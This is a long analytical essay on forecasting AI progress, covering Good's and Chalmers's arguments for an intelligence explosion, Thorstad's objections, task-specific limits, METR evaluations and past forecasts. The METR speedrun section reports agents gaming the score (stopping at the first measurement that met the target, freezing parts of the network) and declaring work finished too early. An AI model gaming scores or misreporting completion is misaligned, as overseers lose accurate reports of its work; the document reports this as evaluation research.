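A game-playing program that learns by playing against itself doesn't need human examples, so it can practise for as long as someone pays for the computers. In AlphaZero-style programs, the opponent improves at the same rate as the program. A mathematics system can also attempt any number of formal problems, though someone or something has to supply problems worth solving. This kind of practice covers only the situations that arise during it. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one type of neural network as the cause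 of KataGo's weakness and suspect self-play itself, since a program that plays only equal opponents may seldom see the strange positions a much weaker player would create.

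## What could set a ceiling on ability above the human level?

Chess and Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human players, but every finite game has a best possible way to play, which no program can improve on. Forecasts of AI far above human ability assume that any similar limit on general ability is far above the human level. The main argument for that assumption is decades older than the data used in the forecasts.

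### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion".

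Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far above people. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, adds the steps that lead up to it. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

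1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon" means within decades. Each step also assumes that no war, ban or lack of interest stops the work.

The second premise relies on an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no easy way to improve the method. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same drawback, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

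Today's systems are built with machine learning, which in board games has produced programs well above the best humans. Language models are a less clear case. Pretraining on human writing is a little like copying, which could tie a model's ability to the human level, though predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has no such tie to human performance.

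An opponent could still object that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit so recently. This reply works well against a ceiling exactly at the human level, but much less well against one some way above it.

### Proportional and shrinking gains

The third premise depends on a stronger assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases more than 100-fold after 49 generations.

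Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection of this kind. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain. The table compares this pattern with constant gains and with gains that shrink more slowly, where each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation number.

| Gains in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
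|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 times | 117 times | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | no limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

If each generation's gain in intelligence is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence has a ceiling. If the gains shrink more slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), it has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10¹⁹ to grow a hundredfold, so the lack of a ceiling makes no practical difference. Nobody could tell the two sequences apart after two generations, because both begin with 10% and 5%.

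To defend proportionality, Chalmers argues that small differences in ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing helped to design the computer while an average person designs nothing of the kind. The example is not very strong, because Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer in Germany in 1941 without Turing's help, which suggests that computers would have been invented at about that time anyway. Chalmers also notes that his argument needs proportionality to hold only for a hundred or so generations of one kind of system, not forever or for every kind.

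The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence doubles from 100 to 200 and again to 400, its logarithm (base 10) rises by 15% and then by 13%, so proportional gains on one scale shrink on the other. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that match an intuitive sense of intelligence, but there is little agreement about which scale that would be, as the ECI and the time horizon have already shown.

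Chalmers also has a version of the argument that relies on one self-improving ability, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it, rather than on a single quantity called intelligence. This is closer to what AI companies are now attempting. It also allows programming ability to grow very fast while some other skill, such as settling a war, hardly improves.

### From ape to human

Evolution offers some evidence on whether intelligence gets harder to improve near the human level. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so natural selection favours a larger brain only if the benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh the extra energy it uses. The brains of human ancestors about tripled in size over roughly three million years.

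In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky takes this growth in brain size as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. He rejects the simpler reading that tripling a computer should have a similar effect to tripling an ape's brain, which produces a human mind, because the wiring may be responsible for gains attributed to size.

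If improvements had been getting steeply harder, brains should have stopped growing much earlier. Their growth is therefore evidence against a ceiling at or just below the human level. But natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction, and a slight advantage in outwitting rivals can increase it a great deal even if it adds little to the ability to do science. The evidence also ends with the human brain, so applying it to machines far more capable than people is another extrapolation.

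### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that these arguments assume very fast growth over several orders of magnitude, which needs strong evidence that their defenders haven't supplied. Thorstad does not try to show that superintelligence is physically impossible. The paper cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

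Progress may slow because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Stricter safety rules explain part of this fall, but farming and computer chips show a similar pattern. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

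Chips are Thorstad's most relevant example. Their capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. But capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the 18-fold increase in effort was small by comparison. Better AI can also do AI research, whereas better chips did not produce more chip researchers. Whether that extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty depends on *r* in the feedback equation, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the dividing line.

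Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 90% of the work of designing its successor a thousand times as fast, while the other 10% takes as long as before. The whole project then goes only 9.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 10. The usual reply is that companies will work on the remaining 10% once it holds them up. That is plausible for paperwork but much less so for an experiment that takes a year.

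Physical limits are the last of these objections, and Chalmers agrees that they rule out endless growth. But these limits seem far away. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and light is three million times as fast. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A modern AI chip uses very roughly 10⁻¹² joules for one arithmetic operation. Even if each operation erased several thousand bits, future chips could in principle be tens of thousands of times as efficient as today's.

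### Ceilings on particular tasks

Some tasks have an exact limit on ability. In a finite game, the limit is perfect play, and how far the best human falls short of it varies a great deal from game to game. Researchers proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so no player, however intelligent, can beat a program that plays perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, was already close to this limit, since he lost only a handful of games in four decades. In chess, programs are rated hundreds of points above any human, and nobody knows how much further they could improve.

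Randomness limits prediction. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the tosses are independent, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. The irreducible term in the scaling laws for training loss is the same kind of limit. These limits depend on what the predictor knows. Someone who could measure the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand might do much better than 70%.

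Weather is hard to predict even though it follows known physical laws, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there may be a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, however accurate the measurements, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose an error in the largest weather systems takes seven days to ruin a forecast. An error in systems half that size takes an extra three and a half days to spread up to them, one in still smaller systems adds another one and three quarters, and so on. The total never exceeds 14 days. If errors instead doubled every two days at every scale, measurements a thousand times as accurate would add 20 days of useful forecast, and better instruments could extend forecasts without limit. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. A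 more able system could not forecast past such a limit, but it could still design better flood defences.

Some problems need more computation than anyone could ever have. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese science news report, explains that ten on-off switches have about a thousand possible settings, and a few hundred have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. A computer that had tried a billion billion settings a second since the Big Bang would by now have finished a problem with 118 switches. This limit applies only to trying every setting, and a cleverer method might avoid most of the work. But for a few problems, such as perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that every method needs time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

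Finally, some experiments take a fixed amount of time. To learn whether a drug helps patients survive for ten years, a researcher has to wait ten years. A more intelligent researcher could choose a better drug to test, run many trials at once, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts survival. But confirming that the sign is reliable also takes ten years, at least the first time. Such delays limit how fast knowledge grows, but not how much a system can eventually know.

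None of these limits caps ability in general. A program that plays checkers perfectly can't get better at checkers. A child who has mastered noughts and crosses can't get better at that game either, but still learns other things. A ceiling on a task matters for a forecast only if the forecast is about that task or depends on it. For example, someone who expects AI to cure a slow-progressing disease within two years has to explain how the trials would finish in time.

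### A supposed limit that was false

Theorists can also be wrong about where a limit is. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether a set of switches can be arranged to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of switches and *c* is some fixed number above zero. If *c* were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double this minimum.

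Theorists believed the hypothesis widely enough to base many other results on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted it. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, a post on the blog they share, give the new running time. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

where O(…) allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent still grows with *n*, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Lean has checked proofs from both companies.

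The evidence for the hypothesis had been weaker than its reputation suggested. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed it and two similar conjectures. The main reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and found none, which Gasarch had already noted was not mathematical evidence. All three conjectures were disproved in about a month. A forecaster who infers a ceiling on AI ability from repeated failures to pass some level is reasoning the same way.

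The practical limit has hardly moved, however. If the constant multiplier is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the new exponent is no better than *n* at 65,536 switches, and it falls to half of *n* only at 2²⁵⁶ switches, a number with 78 digits. The actual algorithm is worse: Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, so it offers no improvement on any problem that fits in a computer's memory. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will beat the programs people already use for such problems. Another of the new algorithms, which finds three numbers in a list that add up to zero, lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. With a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constants.

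Theorists can also wrongly expect there to be no limit. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ steps by the school method, and better methods had lowered the exponent for decades. Many experts were very confident that it could reach 2, according to Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). In October OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of essentially 2.25, and in November it proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic operations can have a lower one. Methods that work directly on bits might still do better, as Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

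### What is still unproved about P and NP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Fortnow illustrates the difference in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group.

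Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most theorists believe they do. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle the question, because the new running time for 3-SAT still grows faster than any polynomial. The speedup also doesn't extend to every problem in NP. The best methods for finding the shortest tour of *n* cities still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

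In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture related to P ≠ NP that concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), theorists had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Fortnow still does not expect people or machines to prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime, because a proof would have to rule out every possible efficient method and nobody has a good approach. A commenter replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that many problems once looked just as hopeless.

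Learning whether P equals NP would give only limited evidence about a ceiling on AI. If they are equal, a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems might still be too slow to use. If they differ, every polynomial-time method will fail on some instances of these problems, but existing programs solve many of the instances people care about.

### Looking for a general ceiling

Jones could measure how far each Hex program was from the ceiling because a perfect player already existed. There is no perfect scientist or engineer to compare AI systems with. Most benchmarks have a maximum score set by their designers, and the ECI has no maximum. The irreducible loss limits how well anyone can predict text, not how well a system can do other work.

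A plateau in progress could mean that AI had reached a ceiling, but it could also mean that one method had stopped producing gains, that companies had stopped buying more computers, or that the remaining tasks were unusually hard. And, as with the time horizon, a fitted curve gives little idea of where it will level off until much of the rise has already happened.

Failures are just as hard to interpret. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, its system had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. The rest could include false conjectures, problems that no feasible amount of computation can solve, and problems that a slightly better model would solve. Seven weeks after the release, a proof established that 2.25 is the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication. Aaronson had expected that proving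 any exponent above 2 was necessary would be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

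## Do test results carry over to open-ended work?

Anyone who forecasts what AI will do in the world from a trend in test scores must assume that work outside the test will keep improving as scores rise. But scores can be a poor measure of what a system can do even on the test's own tasks, and real work may require skills that no test task does.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Elicitation means trying to get an AI system's best performance by giving it suitable instructions, tools and a large enough budget. Poor elicitation makes a score too low, so METR tries out each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the surrounding software that works best, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough budget.

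Results on open-ended work can depend heavily on the budget. In 2026 METR asked AI agents, models that work on their own with tools, to shorten the training of a small language model. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.8 had found an improvement of about 0.1% after spending $120 and about 1.3% after $3,300. A tester with a limit of $100 would have concluded that it could barely shorten the training. The agents also tended to say they had finished before trying very hard, so METR's software prompted them to continue.

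A score is also too low if the test rejects good work. OpenAI warns that coding benchmarks often take their tests from real software projects, where a programmer wrote them to check one particular fix. A different fix that works equally well may fail them.

Contamination, the leaking of answers into training data, makes test scores too high. METR found it when it started agents from an old record in the same speed contest, because people had long ago published faster solutions. For its main results, METR used a starting point from March 2026, and it believes the models had not been trained on any later solutions. But that starting point already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy ones for the agents to find.

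Agents can also cheat the scoring. The contest's target was a set loss on text kept out of training, and Opus 4.8 cut its time by stopping at the first measurement that reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. METR treats both as a special case of "reward hacking", which means gaming a score without doing what it is meant to reward. Luck also inflated some results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

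As with METR's human times, a constant error barely affects a trend, but a growing error can create the appearance of one. If true success stays at 50% while leaked answers add five points a year, the score rises steadily and a forecaster will extrapolate the rise.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. An AI system changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) covering 95 problems, without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before.

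The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes. Reviewers evidently disagree with each other considerably, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of these rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem. The tests had wrongly rejected good work on only 1 of 27 problems that METR checked.

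Whether this gap is growing matters more to a forecaster. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is good evidence that the gap exists, but it doesn't reliably show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

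METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a change after review. The study covers only models from September 2025 or earlier and small fixes, whose human versions averaged 17 changed lines. The acceptance rate may also understate progress. It barely moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

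### Work that needs a judge

A program can test code, but nobody can write one that decides whether a research question is worth a year's work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests in METR's November 2026 update useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Yet METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Evidently a design could clear the bar without being useful to METR's staff. A count of useful designs would have been zero both times and missed the improvement. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. That seems right, since a few grades from a few colleagues aren't enough to estimate a doubling time.

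### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon as a more precise measure of research ability than pass-or-fail tasks allow. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck, while people keep making progress. If people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent stops improving at 1.2%, its expenditure horizon is 1.2 × $2,500, or $3,000. The agent may achieve more than people on a smaller budget, but people achieve more on a larger one.

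Unlike the time horizon, this measure gives credit for partial progress, so it needs fewer runs to tell two models apart. It also includes the cost of experiments, which task length doesn't include. METR applies it to a problem that skilled people have already worked hard on, so an agent can't do well just by repeating what is in textbooks.

METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight graphics processors as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind every record. From these it estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let each agent spend up to $10,000 over five days.

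GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. The two strongest agents did better, but their horizons depend heavily on what human work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

By the middle estimate, Opus 4.8 achieved about as much as $3,300 of human labour would, in a contest that has taken about $250,000 of human labour so far. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. Most of the other changes were "fiddling with knobs", which is less useful for training other models.

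The measure doesn't reach far above the human level. If agents stop falling behind at large budgets, the two curves never cross and there is no expenditure horizon. METR would then compare the cost of a 1% improvement directly. The measure is closer to real research than most tests, but it requires a score that a computer can calculate, so it leaves out the choice of what to work on. METR (2026) limited its claim in the same way when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2. It called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", largely because of results on a budget version of this contest.

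### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published agents' success rates on tasks that its own researchers gave them, rather than on tasks designed as tests. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often the agents completed these tasks without anyone stepping in.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
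| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can be used to convert these rates into a rough time horizon. If tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric mean of each group's limits), the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, not much more slowly than on METR's tests, but METR's November figure of 40 hours is about 18 times the October estimate.

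Part of that ratio comes from how people count hours. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project. If a newcomer would take three times as long as the researcher on the same task, the ratio falls to six.

The rise since March is also uncertain because the researchers changed what they delegated. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If researchers had delegated only that kind of coding in March, and a mix of 39% checks and 61% coding by October, the success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. This shift is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the published rates can't rule it out.

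Naam draws a much gloomier conclusion from similar data. At 80% success, Naam finds that the horizons implied by models' ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is growing. With the best models of September 2026, the ratio for OpenAI rises to 133. That ratio assumes an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam inferred from ECI scores. With the same β of 0.6 as before, METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of only about eight hours, and a ratio of about 40.

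The choice of 80% also matters. Based on the rates in the table, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. The 80% estimates are rough because they are far shorter than the tasks. Delegated tasks include some that nobody could complete, such as testing an idea that turns out to make no sense. If 15% are like that, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of changes written by people, so human programmers would have no 80% horizon by that standard.

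### From more code to faster progress

Even good work on single tasks may not produce equally fast progress overall. OpenAI's agents now run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, after an elevenfold increase, but The Rundown AI points out that running time reveals little about the quality of the results. The researchers also now write code faster and run more experiments. OpenAI still expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many other possible bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, 2026). For example, people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. Extrapolating from the growth in code or running time would therefore probably overestimate progress.

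There are signs that people using AI are completing larger pieces of work. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into its public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. But three AI models made those time estimates, and the estimates from METR's similar method for the speedrun agreed only weakly with the contestants' own accounts. The changes also came from people using AI, not from AI working alone.

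Another check is to count discoveries. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate (described in METR's *Notes*). This avoids the artificial conditions of a benchmark, but in a simple count a minor bug counts as much as a famous theorem. The count can also rise because more people are searching. The study also came two months before OpenAI released its solutions to 372 open problems.

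### A widening gap or a delay?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy work, including whole research projects. Expert reviewers decisively rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues still expect AI to improve quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they object that most evaluations of it use tasks with easily checked answers.

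There is good reason to expect such a gap. In reinforcement learning, a program can reward a correct proof within seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether a new research direction was worthwhile, and by then the developers have trained several more models. Epoch AI found a faster trend in mathematics and programming, which fits this account.

Open-ended ability may instead follow the same trend with a delay. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields, at very different levels. METR's Thomas Kwa writes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models have poor vision. If horizons double every four months and that ratio stays constant, computer use trails software by 21 to 27 months. Ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved within a year. When interviewers asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's staff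 credited people with them, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. They still criticised the agents' research judgement.

OpenAI's plans depend on a short delay between automating well-defined tasks and automating open-ended research. OpenAI reports that it has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. If the time horizon on its delegated tasks kept doubling every 3.6 to 5 months from 2.2 hours, it would reach 40 hours between January and July 2028. Even then, users would still be choosing the tasks.

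Neither side has enough evidence to establish a trend. The case for a growing gap rests on one round of rejected papers, and the case that it will close rests on a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above". The two sides may not disagree, depending on the unit used to measure the gap. The next table starts from horizons of 40 hours on tests and 2.2 hours on delegated work, and assumes that the test horizon doubles every four months. If delegated work lags by a fixed delay, its horizon also doubles every four months. If the gap is widening, it doubles every eight months.

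| Years from now | Tests | Delegated work, constant delay | Delegated work, widening gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 | 320 hours | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| 2 | 2,560 hours | 141 hours | 18 hours |

Even if work outside the tests stays 17 months behind the test results, the difference in hours grows from 38 to about 2,400. The delay in months is more useful for forecasting distant capabilities, because it shows whether a date read off the test trend needs a fixed correction or one that keeps growing.

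The two forecasts for delegated work differ by a factor of 2.8 after one year, which is within the error of many time-horizon estimates, and by a factor of eight after two. Researchers could find out sooner which forecast is more accurate by giving the same open-ended tasks to old and new models together, as METR did with code changes. They would need to keep the tasks and budgets fixed, hide from graders which model did the work, and have people do the same tasks for comparison. Grading with partial credit would be more useful than pass or fail, since the weaker models would otherwise all score zero.

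Researchers could also compare models that score alike on verifiable tasks but had different amounts of reinforcement learning. If the models with more of it do worse on open-ended work, some of the progress on tests is not carrying over, and further training of the same kind would widen the gap. If they do equally well, the skills probably transfer, and a delay becomes the more likely explanation.

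## How have past extrapolations turned out?

Many published forecasts of AI progress have now passed their target dates. Most of the forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A few surprises account for much of that pattern, though, and almost none of the forecasts looked more than four years ahead.

### Contest mathematics and the Olympiad

In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool per question and could use any method, including extending trends and weighing experts' views. They predicted a score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the score on 30 June 2022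 was 50.3%, about the level they had expected three years later.

Google published that result, from Minerva, a language model with a large amount of extra training on mathematical text, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have looked too optimistic if Google had published a day later.

Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of their error on MMLU, where they predicted 57% and the result was about 68%. The limit can't explain the error on MATH. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record that Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500, worked without the limit and still gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50.3% in 2026. Progress was slower than predicted on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether programs can recognise images altered to fool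 them.

The next year's forecasts were much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several sets of predictions for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own. The MATH score of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were slightly better than his, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. But no jump as large as Minerva's occurred that year, so these results don't show that anyone had learned to predict such jumps.

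A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts, respectively, assigned to the scores AI reached on other benchmarks. These were 9.3% and 21.4% for MATH, 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a reading test.

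One unlikely event doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, because things with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. Better language models raise all four scores at once, so the four outcomes were not independent. Treating them as independent would make the chance of all four 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts', which greatly overstates the evidence against the superforecasters. The superforecasters weren't pessimistic about every technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

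Forecasts about unsolved problems did worse. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

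### The early milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions based on trends, a simulation and a good deal of judgement. Its authors later graded them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

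Revenue grew slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule. In the scenario, the leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario's figure for September 2026 was $38 billion, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at about $65 billion.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) grades the coding prediction much more favorably. It credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September. The September score was three points below the prediction and a month late. These higher figures presumably come from runs in which the model tried each problem several times and software picked the best attempt. The scenario hadn't specified how many attempts to allow.

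The AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over all the measurable predictions. The project averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average gives 75%. At 65% of that pace, an event that the scenario places at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would take about 51 months and happen in mid-2029.

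That correction soon looked wrong. In early 2026 the scenario's authors judged that AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The pace measured over nine months had poorly predicted the pace over the next nine, although the November calculation relies on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

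The scenario's published time-horizon curve, which later looked far too steep, contained a plotting error. Horizons in 2025 grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve but 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the underlying model, so judging the method by the published curve partly measures the plotting error.

### Two forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours by year-end. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles.

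Within weeks of the January forecasts, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

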